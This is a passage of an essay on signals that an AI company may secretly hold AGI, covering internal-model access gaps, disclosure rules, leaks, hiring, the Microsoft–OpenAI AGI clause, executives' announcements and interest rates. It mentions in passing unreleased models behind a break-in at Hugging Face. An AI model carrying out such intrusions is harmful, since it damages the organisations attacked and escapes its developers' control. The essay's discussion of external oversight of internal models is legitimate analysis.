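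### A model that was never meant for release

A lag can't be measured if the model is never released. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which its staff were using "heavily" and which it did not plan to release. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

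The size of Model 2's lead depends on the measure. According to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, it led by 1.5 points on Anthropic's general capabilities index, or about one month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2's abilities because Anthropic didn't bother to give it many general skills. If so, the gap was widest in AI research, as one would expect of a model kept for private use. The research test may be noisy, though, since the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, higher than Mythos 5.

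A single figure for the gap can therefore mislead. The general index, where the lead was small, is relevant to AGI in the sense of a system that does most jobs, while the other test is relevant to recursive self-improvement.

### When the lag is constant but progress speeds up

A company can also keep its release schedule unchanged while the access gap grows. Suppose that U(t) is the speed-up that the best internal model gives to AI software research at time t, and that outsiders are always a period δ behind. Then:

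access gap = U(t) ÷ U(t − δ)

If U grows by the same percentage every month, this ratio never changes. If the percentage itself rises, the ratio rises too.

The LessWrong post illustrates this with figures from the AI Futures model, a forecast of how AI might accelerate its own development. The ratios below are calculated from the post's figures. The post puts question marks beside the outsiders' figures for June 2028.

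| Date | Insiders' speed-up | Outsiders, 3 months behind | Ratio | Outsiders, 6 months behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 9 | 3.3 | 25 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 20 | 9 | 189 |

The 84 that outsiders have in May is the same 84 that insiders had in February. The lag stays at three months, but the gap grows from 1.4 to about 20 in eleven months, and someone who watched only the release dates would not notice that growth.

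All of these numbers come from a model. Nobody has observed an 84-fold speed-up, and the dates could be wrong by years. The post says its table probably overstates the gap, because AI speeds up most outsiders' work less than it speeds up software research.

There is some measured evidence of a milder acceleration. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic from the inside in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At that pace, a three-month lag covers as much progress as six months did in the earlier period, or about four to nine months across the range.

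Outsiders have one way to detect this from public information. If releases stay on schedule while progress accelerates, each public model should bring a larger improvement than the last. In the table, outsiders go from a 9-fold to an 84-fold speed-up between one February and the following May. Observers should therefore track the size of each improvement as well as the release date. But a large improvement can also come simply from building a larger model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new and larger class of model. A company can make such an improvement once by spending more on computation, and then return to its earlier pace.

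### Internal models that show themselves through results

Outsiders can sometimes learn what an internal model can do from what it has done. The clearest case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic mathematician produced in November 2026 with an unreleased research version of Claude. The proof was written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, so nobody had to take Anthropic's word that it was correct. Mills also cites an unreleased OpenAI model that helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems, and the unreleased models responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

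A result like this shows the least that the internal model can do. It establishes an access gap only if public models can't do the same with similar help and a similar amount of computation. This is easy to misjudge. Anthropic says, for instance, that weaker models could also find the software flaws behind the US government's June order against Fable 5. The Riemann proof is much stronger evidence because so many people had already tried, but outsiders depend on Anthropic's account of which model it used and how much the mathematician contributed.

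The evidence is also lopsided because it comes from mathematics and hacking, where success is obvious. A model that had become an excellent manager would leave no comparable evidence. Companies also choose which successes to publish, but they have less control over accidents. Hugging Face would have known about the break-in whatever OpenAI decided to announce, so a powerful model's mistakes could still expose a company that was using it secretly.

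### Disclosure and its limits

The companies could settle much of this by publishing figures on their internal models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they report how these models score on tests of AI research, how they differ from public models, and what share of the company's internal AI use runs on them. It proposes that companies report new scores with every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

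The share of internal use is an especially good measure, since employees who can choose between models will usually pick the better one. If they did nearly all their work with unreleased models, the gap would probably be large. Charnock and colleagues concede that publishing such figures could reveal a company's strategy or lead rivals to move more computing power into their own research. They propose that companies publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted third parties.

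SB 53 requires developers to send California quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but doesn't specify what they must disclose about the models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that laws of this kind don't clearly distinguish "research", which is exempt, from "deployment", which they regulate. A company might use an internal model for most of its work and still call that use research.

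Voluntary inspections have gone further. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models, whether or not a release was coming. But any of them could have withdrawn without the public hearing about it, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. METR later studied Anthropic alone for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, but a company that had AGI could give the same reason just as plausibly.

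### Leaks, whistleblowers and false leaks

Without disclosure, outsiders depend on people talking, which they often do. Buck hears what sound like important proprietary secrets from researchers at the leading companies, and good gossip about one company from friends at another. Some people interviewed by Field and colleagues also expected a culture of boasting to work against secrecy.

Buck expects the gossip to stop if AI begins to accelerate research sharply, which is when the gossip would be most useful. A commenter on the LessWrong post thinks a company might by then restrict its best model to a small group, so most employees would have nothing to leak. Replacing some staff with AI systems would make this easier, because a company can monitor everything the systems write and erase their memories afterwards.

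Outside evaluators may not raise the alarm either. Commenters on the same post argued about whether METR should reveal which special access it has. One side thought disclosure would attract hackers and prompt other groups to pester the companies for the same access. The other side thought it "clearly very bad" if evaluators couldn't complain publicly about lacking access. METR did disclose that OpenAI had let it test GPT-5.6 without the usual safeguards.

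A whistleblower would also have to be believed. People have announced secret breakthroughs at AI companies for years, so one more post claiming that AGI exists is almost no evidence that it does. A company could spread false leaks so that people ignored real ones, though there is no good evidence that any company has done so. If, to use invented numbers, such rumours circulated in 95% of years when a company had AGI and in 80% of years when it didn't, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.2. If journalists obtained and authenticated a large set of internal research logs, the figures might be 20% and 1%, for a ratio of 20. Such logs would be worth taking seriously, though they would usually not appear even if a company had AGI.

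### The proposal to release models before using them for research

Some people would rather limit the gap by law than try to detect it. In November 2026, Amodei suggested a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Dwarkesh Patel would also require the company to keep the model publicly available throughout the waiting period, which would last at least 90 days. He hopes this would alert the public and governments to what AI can do, keep power from concentrating in one company, and give companies time to find a model's faults.

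The rule would have greatly affected Anthropic in 2026. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so the company could not have used Mythos 5 to build a successor until 7 September at the earliest, or 26 September if the 19 days when Fable 5 was unavailable didn't count. Model 2 was never released, so Anthropic could not have used it that way at all.

*Beware delaying public deployment* had taken a similar position some months earlier. It argues that the AI that automates research shapes the goals of every later model, so checks that apply only before a public release come too late. It acknowledges two drawbacks of public release. Public models help competitors catch up, which it describes as perhaps the biggest drawback, and they may help criminals in the short term. Patel responds to the worry about misuse by arguing that safeguards too weak for the public are also too weak for a model that is building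 its own successor.

He would let public models refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use them for it during the waiting period. This exception makes the rule more practical but less informative. Outsiders would know that the model existed and could test it on law, medicine or accounting, which would help them recognise AGI in the sense of a system that can do most jobs, but they couldn't test its ability to do frontier AI research, which is what the waiting period is meant to control. Someone would also have to check that the company wasn't using a newer model in its own data centres, and a regulator would need the kind of inside access to do this that METR has so far had only by invitation.

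## Hiring, contracts and announcements as signals

Few people will ever get the access to internal models that METR had, but anyone can watch whom AI companies hire and lose, what they sell, which contracts they sign and what their executives claim. These acts are better evidence when someone gives something up by doing them. An executive gives up nothing by announcing AGI, whereas a company that stops recruiting engineers goes without their work and a researcher who resigns goes without a salary.

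### Hiring

Benjamin Todd reads OpenAI's definition of AGI as requiring a system that employers would prefer to a person for almost any job. On that reading, the company that built the system should be the first employer to prefer it. The company would stop recruiting software engineers, so open engineering vacancies would be evidence that it does not have AGI.

Hiring is a much better signal of a system that can do all of an engineer's job than of one that can do most of it. If AI does nine-tenths of the work on each piece of software and a person does the rest, each engineer can produce ten times as much. A company that wants ten times as much software then needs the same number of engineers as before, and one that wants twenty times as much has to hire. Fast-growing companies may well want that much more. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, for example, was more than three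 times its revenue for the whole of 2025.

Once AI can do the last tenth of the job too, growth no longer explains the vacancies, because the company can run more copies of the system instead, unless the system costs more to run than an engineer costs to employ. If the company keeps hiring engineers, that is therefore fair evidence that it doesn't have a cheap system that can do the whole job.

Vacancies in other occupations are weaker evidence. A company whose AI writes all its code still has to build data centres, negotiate with governments and persuade banks to trust its products. If the AI is bad at some of this, the company will hire people to do it, and faster coding may mean it needs more of them. A system could do most economically valuable work and still leave plenty of jobs like these.

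Habit also keeps people in their jobs. In an August 2026 interview, which Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) covers in Chinese, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that after GPT-4 he had expected the software industry to change quickly, but that he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people, including his own. Although he had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, he still clicked through his emails, copied and pasted, and kept a to-do list as he had for twenty years. If Altman hasn't changed how he works, OpenAI's recruiters could easily keep filling jobs the company no longer needs.

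The evidence from inside OpenAI is mixed. In September, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. But an intern-level system would still need supervision, and in Huxiu's account of the August interview, OpenAI was short of talented people and computing power and had dropped some products to free both for more important work. A shortage of talent is better evidence against AGI than a list of vacancies, because a company that could replace its researchers with software would have much less reason to ration people, though it would still be short of chips.

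Companies also freeze hiring when they run out of money or reorganise. A freeze would be stronger evidence of AGI at a company whose revenue and computing power were both growing, especially if it stopped recruiting engineers but still recruited salespeople and electricians. Outsiders could follow this in job advertisements, although companies fill some posts without advertising and leave old advertisements online.

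### Products

Another argument is that if a company puts scarce chips and staff into a video app instead of its next model, or builds an advertising business, its managers may not expect to have AGI soon.

The obvious confounder is the need for cash, as OpenAI's case shows. In *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, Long describes a podcast interview from mid-2026 in which Altman explained why the company had expanded so widely. He said that in early 2025 OpenAI was buying huge amounts of computing power and worried that its revenue wouldn't keep up. It went into consumer apps and media partly as a hedge, because they would use the chips if its main business grew slowly. Altman said this sounded absurd in hindsight, since the industry's revenue had grown faster than anyone expected.

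On this account, the apps were a sign of doubt about revenue, not about the technology. The two doubts are related, because a company certain of having AGI within a year would hardly worry about finding customers. But a company that expected AGI in five years would also have reason to build apps, since it would have to pay for its chips until then. Altman was also explaining his own mistake, and describing it as too much caution about revenue reflects well on him.

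Advertising is even weaker evidence than a video app. It brings in money from users who pay nothing, and it requires fewer chips than making videos. A company that believes AGI is close and will need enormous computing power has more reason to sell advertising than one that doesn't.

OpenAI later gave up several of these products, including its Atlas browser and Sora, a video generator it had worked on with Disney. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the decision to concentrate on text models. He told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate over how far these models could go was settled: "it is going to go to AGI".

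Anyone who took Sora's launch as a sign that AGI was far off should also take its closure as a sign that AGI had come closer. Few people would put much weight on the closure, though, because it has a simpler explanation. OpenAI had started the apps in case demand for its models fell short of expectations, and that had not happened.

Altman also said in the podcast that OpenAI didn't want to take over every start-up, and would rather sell the best and cheapest AI for others to build on. The release-cessation test predicts the opposite for a company close to AGI, and Altman said in the same interview that AGI was very close. However, the strategy he described was making a great deal of money at the time, and he could change it.

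### Departures

When a researcher leaves a leading AI company, outsiders can interpret it in two ways. The researcher may have lost faith in the company's technology, which would suggest AGI is further off than the company implies, or may have seen something alarming, which would suggest it is closer.

Jacob Coxon's explanation for leaving Anthropic on 8 September 2026, quoted by Axios, rules out disappointing results as the reason. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and said that neither was acting responsibly. He had lost faith in the companies' conduct and was worried by how well their technology was advancing. Someone who knew only that he had left might have suspected that progress was disappointing, so a departure is hard to interpret without the stated reason.

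Even so, Coxon warned about where the race towards superintelligence would end. He did not announce that Anthropic had AGI, and a company racing towards superintelligence presumably hasn't reached it. He could have held the same view if Anthropic's best internal model had been no better than the one it sold.

His colleagues' reactions make the departure itself look even less informative. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but he stayed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also stayed, though he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Whether people resign depends on where they think they can do the most good, as well as on how alarmed they are.

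Coxon's resignation may be strong evidence that he believes what he says, even if it is weak evidence of AGI. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed out that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. That is a good reason to discount warnings from executives who carry on as before, but it hardly applies to an employee who gives up his job.

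The number of employees is a further problem. Suppose that a company without AGI has 2,000 researchers and that each has a 0.1% chance of resigning with a public warning in a given year. The chance of at least one such resignation is then:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

A single alarmed resignation would have a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.2, even if AGI were certain to cause one. A dozen in the same month would be much harder to explain by chance, but they would not be independent. One person's public departure can encourage others who have been hesitating, just as one student reporting the smoke in Latané and Darley's experiment might have prompted the others to leave the waiting room.

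On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. That disclosure was much better evidence of how far internal models had got than the resignation was.

### The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years, one contract made large sums of money depend on whether AGI existed. In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in exchange for access to its technology, as The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* recounts. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to that technology. The companies changed how they would recognise AGI twice before they dropped the idea:

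| Date | Test for AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| 2023 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in total profits | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel of experts verifies it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's research |
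| April 2026 | None | Nothing |

The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it was 36 pages long and defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter.

A contract needs a more precise definition of AGI than a charter does, because both sides must be able to apply it. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, since it would get its technology back, while Microsoft had reason to dispute any such declaration for as long as it could. With billions of dollars at stake, neither company's opinion on whether AGI had arrived would have been very reliable, and a court would have struggled to decide what counted as "most economically valuable work".

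**The profit threshold.** In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a summary of the documents, which The Information described in December 2024.

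The threshold makes sense as protection for an investor. A Microsoft memo from January 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion, according to California Insider. If OpenAI could declare AGI only once it was able to pay its early investors in full, Microsoft would keep its rights at least until it could expect its money. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* judged the clause decidedly in Microsoft's favour. OpenAI had never made a profit and was heading for about $4 billion of revenue in 2024, so the partnership looked likely to last practically for ever. Thurrott assumed that the $100 billion meant annual profits, but the reported wording refers to total profits, which would be much easier to reach, though still a distant prospect in 2024.

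The threshold is a poor test of what an AI system can do. Oil producers and search engine companies have earned $100 billion without AGI. Because the figure is a total, a business that made $10 billion a year would reach it in ten years even if its product never improved. A company with AGI could also fall short. If several companies had it, competition could push prices down until none of them made much profit. A company that kept AGI private and used it only for research, as the release-cessation test predicts, might report enormous losses.

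The target could also move for reasons unconnected with AI. Microsoft's $92 billion was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, plus inflation. Even without inflation, four rises would have taken it to about $191 billion. If the threshold for AGI followed the investors' entitlement, as its wording suggests, a system that counted as AGI one year might not have counted the next.

The profit figure had an advantage as a test because accountants can check profits but have no comparable way to measure intelligence. Microsoft and OpenAI needed to know when their obligations would end, so an arbitrary figure they both accepted was better than a deeper definition they would dispute. The advantage was limited, though, because the clause referred to the ability to generate profits, and someone would still have had to forecast what OpenAI's systems could earn.

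On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In the announcement, OpenAI did not say who would sit on the panel or what evidence its members would see. A panel with access to the models could have judged them directly, which would have been far better than guessing from job advertisements.

The new terms reduced what Microsoft could lose. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Verification of AGI would still end its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, which was 20% according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a 20% share would be $2 billion for that quarter.

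Under one provision of the contract, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's confidential research, including models meant only for internal use, until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. If OpenAI had built AGI and secretly kept it for its own use, Microsoft would have had a claim to it. To end those rights before 2031, OpenAI would have had to tell the panel. The contract therefore discouraged OpenAI from secretly keeping AGI for itself, which is the behaviour the release-cessation test is meant to detect.

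In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that they had not changed their definition of AGI or their process for recognising it. Two months later they dropped both. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, which a report cited by GeekWire put at $38 billion. Microsoft's licence still ran until 2032 but was no longer exclusive. Willison concluded from the wording that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Brockman confirmed in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

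OpenAI did not declare AGI during the six months when a verified declaration would have ended its payments. This is modest evidence that its executives didn't expect a panel to agree. They may have had other reasons for holding back, since Microsoft owned about 27% of the company and OpenAI could get much of what it wanted by negotiating. OpenAI's president announced AGI only four months after the claim stopped having any consequences under the contract. That timing is striking even though the models had improved since April.

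Under the old terms, the most convincing announcement that OpenAI had AGI would have come from Microsoft. Microsoft would have been speaking against its own interest, because it stood to lose its exclusive rights and its share of revenue, and no company is in that position now.

### Announcements

On 18 September 2023, an anonymous account called Jimmy Apples posted on Twitter that "AGI has been achieved internally". The account had correctly predicted the release date of GPT-4, but most people didn't believe the claim, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*. A week later, Altman repeated the sentence in a comment on Reddit. People reacted quickly, some with fear, and he edited the comment to say he was only "memeing".

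The joke was not evidence of AGI, but it showed how little outsiders could have done if he had been serious. The Algorithmic Bridge expected a real claim soon, most likely from Altman. It predicted that he would speak for the whole company, that OpenAI would be almost certain of its claim, and that it would publish results nobody else could replicate. The essay thought it unlikely that OpenAI would let independent auditors examine the system.

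The real claim came three years later and was much vaguer. At a briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman said "I think we're there" and left readers to decide for themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he finished with "Welcome to the AGI era". He was giving a personal opinion. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (Horne, 2026) notes that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI.

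Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks quoted from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), he thought AGI had come in bits and pieces instead of the single big moment he once predicted, and he regarded Astra's ability to operate a computer as a possible starting point. He did not say that Astra had met the definition in OpenAI's charter. A system could operate a computer well, which is useful in many jobs, without doing most of those jobs better than people do.

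Days before the launch, Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on Sources' podcast *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. When asked, he said a declaration of AGI would have no significance, but he also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close.

In January 2025 Altman told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term", as PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports, and that August he told CNBC that it was "not a super useful term", according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI* (2025). He kept using it, though, and at a preview of Astra he told customers that he expected the model to invent new things that mattered, which he called "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

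The two executives probably disagreed less about Astra than about whether the label "AGI" was worth using. A company's announcement of AGI therefore depends partly on an executive's choice of words. A different president might have launched the same model without mentioning AGI, or might have used the term for GPT-5.6, which Altman had already described as near the threshold.

A company can have financial reasons to announce AGI whether or not it has built it. OpenAI was preparing to list its shares and was valued at more than $852 billion. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, agreed with Altman that AGI was a marketing term but told Information Age that OpenAI needed to "achieve" it to keep raising money. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also wrote that AGI had arrived with Astra. He knows a great deal about AI, but Nvidia sells chips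 to companies trying to build AGI, so his support adds little independent evidence.

A financial motive doesn't make the claim false, and announcing AGI also has drawbacks. Siegler thought the announcement would add to the public backlash against AI, because people would hear that AGI had arrived and then find their lives unchanged. A company that cared only about its reputation might have kept quiet.

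Critics could examine Astra, which The Algorithmic Bridge had not expected. The ARC Prize Foundation tested the model on its puzzles and called the results meaningful progress, but would not call it AGI. Walsh said he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. That is a fair objection to the claim that Astra matches every human ability, but a weak one to the claim that it meets the charter's definition, which a system could meet by outperforming people at most paid work even if it failed at some tasks children can do.

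Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to OpenAI's definitions of AGI. What counts as economically valuable work depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI's other definition, systems that are "generally smarter than humans", does not specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools. She concluded that the public evidence could not show that Astra was AGI because there was no stable definition to judge it against. This is a strong objection to Brockman's announcement, which invited each reader to use a different definition, but it goes too far if applied to every use of the term, since an observer can choose one definition and apply it consistently.

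OpenAI also said at the launch that Astra was its first model for which earlier models had played a significant role in supervising the training. Siegler thought this would matter far more than a declaration of AGI if it continued and accelerated. The disclosure got less attention, but it is more useful because it describes a specific change in how the company works, which later disclosures or an inspection like METR's could confirm or contradict.

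Executives could make a declaration of AGI more credible by committing their company to pay if it proves wrong. For example, the company could accept legal liability for its system's work across many professions, or promise customers refunds if independent testers found that the system fell short of a definition published in advance. Brockman's announcement did not commit OpenAI to anything like this.

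## Interest rates, growth and employment as signals

Investors lose money when they misjudge AI, whereas Brockman gave up nothing by announcing AGI. The prices investors set could therefore be better evidence than anything an executive says. Governments compile the statistics on growth and employment, so AI companies can't choose which of those figures to publish.

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, recommended watching four "harbingers of AGI": research breakthroughs, product releases, the deployment of AI across the economy, and financial markets. Research breakthroughs should come before AGI, especially those that automate AI research. Products can show progress towards AGI, but AGI itself would exist for some time before anyone could buy it. Deployment follows each new ability, sometimes by years.

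Financial markets could move before the other indicators, because investors try to act on what they expect, or after them, if investors fail to see AGI coming. Korinek calls markets "inherently noisy" but thinks they usefully complement the other indicators. He expects AGI to bring more investment in AI, higher share prices for companies that benefit, and possibly higher interest rates.

### Why expecting AGI might raise interest rates

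Three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, posted the argument about interest rates on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. It concerns real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation, and "transformative AI", which would either raise economic growth to at least 30% a year or cause human extinction.

Interest rates should rise if investors expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. Suppose a woman earns $50,000 now and is confident she will earn $500,000 in ten years. An extra dollar would do her more good today than when she is rich, so she has little reason to save and some reason to borrow. If most people expect to become much richer, few want to lend and many want to borrow, so rates rise until enough people are willing to lend. Rates also rise if people expect to die soon, since their savings would be no use to them.

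Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg

- **r** is the real interest rate over some period.
- **ρ** is impatience, meaning how much people discount the future simply because it is later. It includes the chance that they won't live to see it.
- **θ** measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. The higher it is, the less a rich person gains from an extra dollar compared with a poor one.
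- **g** is the expected growth of consumption per year.

With ρ = 1% and θ = 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%. If expected growth rises to 10%, the rate rises to 11%, an increase of 8 percentage points. Growth of 30% would give a rate of 31%. The result depends heavily on θ. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic version of the argument, cites a usual range that corresponds to values of θ between 0.5 and 5. Over that range, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% would add 4 to 40 points to the rate.

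Investors are unlikely to be certain about when transformative AI will arrive, so Chow and colleagues also built a simple model with probabilities. It assumes that growth is 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. There is then an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% and a 15% chance that everyone dies. They calculated how much various forecasts should raise the 30-year real interest rate:

| Forecast of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
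|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% chance by 2043 | About 3 |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13 |

The actual American rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, below even the 2.8% the model gives with no prospect of transformative AI. Real rates in the data had never exceeded 5%. The authors concluded that investors either put very little probability on transformative AI within ten years or were badly mistaken.

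Historical data offer some support for the link between growth and interest rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have tended to precede faster growth over the following decade. The 2023 paper added surveys of professional forecasters from 89 countries and found that real rates also rise with expected growth. But these data provide little evidence about how rates would behave before growth of 30%, because no country in them was about to grow that fast.

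Since 2022, AI has gone from writing unreliable code to proving the Riemann hypothesis, while American growth has remained ordinary. Low interest rates therefore predicted growth reasonably well over those four years, but they would have been a poor guide to AI's abilities.

### Objections and replies

Commenters on the forum post doubted that bond prices contained any information about AGI. One argued that a price only aggregates what traders think, and that hardly any traders were considering the probability of transformative AI. Another noted that the trading firm Jane Street doesn't make bets on interest rates that take years to pay off, so an employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

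Chow and colleagues reply that traders have a strong incentive to find out. They estimate that if transformative AI ought to raise long-term rates by 3 percentage points, people who bet on the increase could make about $1 trillion in US government bonds alone. They also give an example of a market apparently uncovering a secret. After the American hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, shares in lithium producers rose by 461%, while shares in producers of radioactive metals stayed flat. The economist Armen Alchian, who worked at RAND, inferred that the bombs contained lithium, and RAND's leaders suppressed his paper.

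Alchian's inference resembles Flyorov's, and it worked because few other events would have made lithium so valuable. Government bond yields are a much less specific signal because they depend on the whole economy. Investors can also be slow to react. Some forum users were preparing for COVID-19 in late January 2020, but American shares began to crash only on 20 February. One commenter defended the market by pointing out that the virus only clearly began spreading in several countries outside China at about that time.

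Another objection is that the bet would pay off too late to enjoy. An investor might wait ten years for others to agree, and by then have tens of millions of dollars but only three years of normal life left. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden catastrophe could prevent the bet from paying off. They suggest that people who expect one should borrow now and spend the money, which benefits them even if nobody else comes to agree. Such borrowing would also raise interest rates, but only if many people did it, and most people can't borrow large sums at close to the government's rate.

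Government borrowing, inflation and central banks also move interest rates. Chow and colleagues account for inflation by using bonds whose payments rise with prices, and argue that growth of 30% would outweigh every other influence. Their argument is convincing only for a large rise in rates. They attributed a smaller rise, of 2 percentage points in the American 30-year real rate in 2022, to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

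The rise in real interest rates from AGI could easily be small. Suppose investors see a one-in-four chance that growth will jump from 2% to 10% seven years from now. With θ = 1, the 10-year real rate would rise by only about half a percentage point, because most of the ten years would pass before the jump, which might not happen. A change in government borrowing could hide a rise of that size completely.

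Uncertainty works in the opposite direction, because people who fear a bad outcome save for it. Under standard assumptions, the rule becomes:

r = ρ + θg − ½θ²Var

Here Var is the variance of growth. With θ = 1, annual growth would need a standard deviation of 40 percentage points to cancel the 8-point rise. Uncertainty about the size of the boom is unlikely to be that large, but uncertainty about who benefits could matter a great deal.

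An office worker who expects AI to take her job has reason to save more, even if she also expects the economy to boom. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model along these lines, and Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his results. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. Chow and colleagues had argued that unequal gains would make little difference, because rich investors have the most influence on asset prices. But if the rich mostly hold shares, worried workers could have a large effect on the price of safe bonds.

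A year earlier, the same economist had reached the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025). In its model, households value wealth for the strategic advantage it will bring once AI arrives, and their expectations push interest rates up well before any breakthrough. An observer therefore has to know which model is closer to the truth before interpreting a change in rates.

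New products could also weaken the link. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) presents Nicholas Decker's objection that better goods would make money more valuable in the future. For instance, if AI is likely to develop a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, people may save to buy it. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could stop rates from rising in anticipation of a boom, though the prospect of extinction would still raise them.

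### Bond yields around model releases

Economists have tested the theory by looking at how bond yields change around news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) originally covered 15 release dates from 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi measured how US government bond yields changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it, and repeated the analysis with 15 days on each side.

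Yields fell around the releases, which means that bond prices rose. An MIT Sloan article on the first version of the study reverses this. At some maturities, yields fell by an average of more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points), and they stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

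To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates. After they corrected for the number of bonds tested, a change this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time in the shorter window and 13% in the longer one. The result was clearer for the 17 releases around which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for AGI earlier. Around the other 13, the change in yields was not statistically significant.

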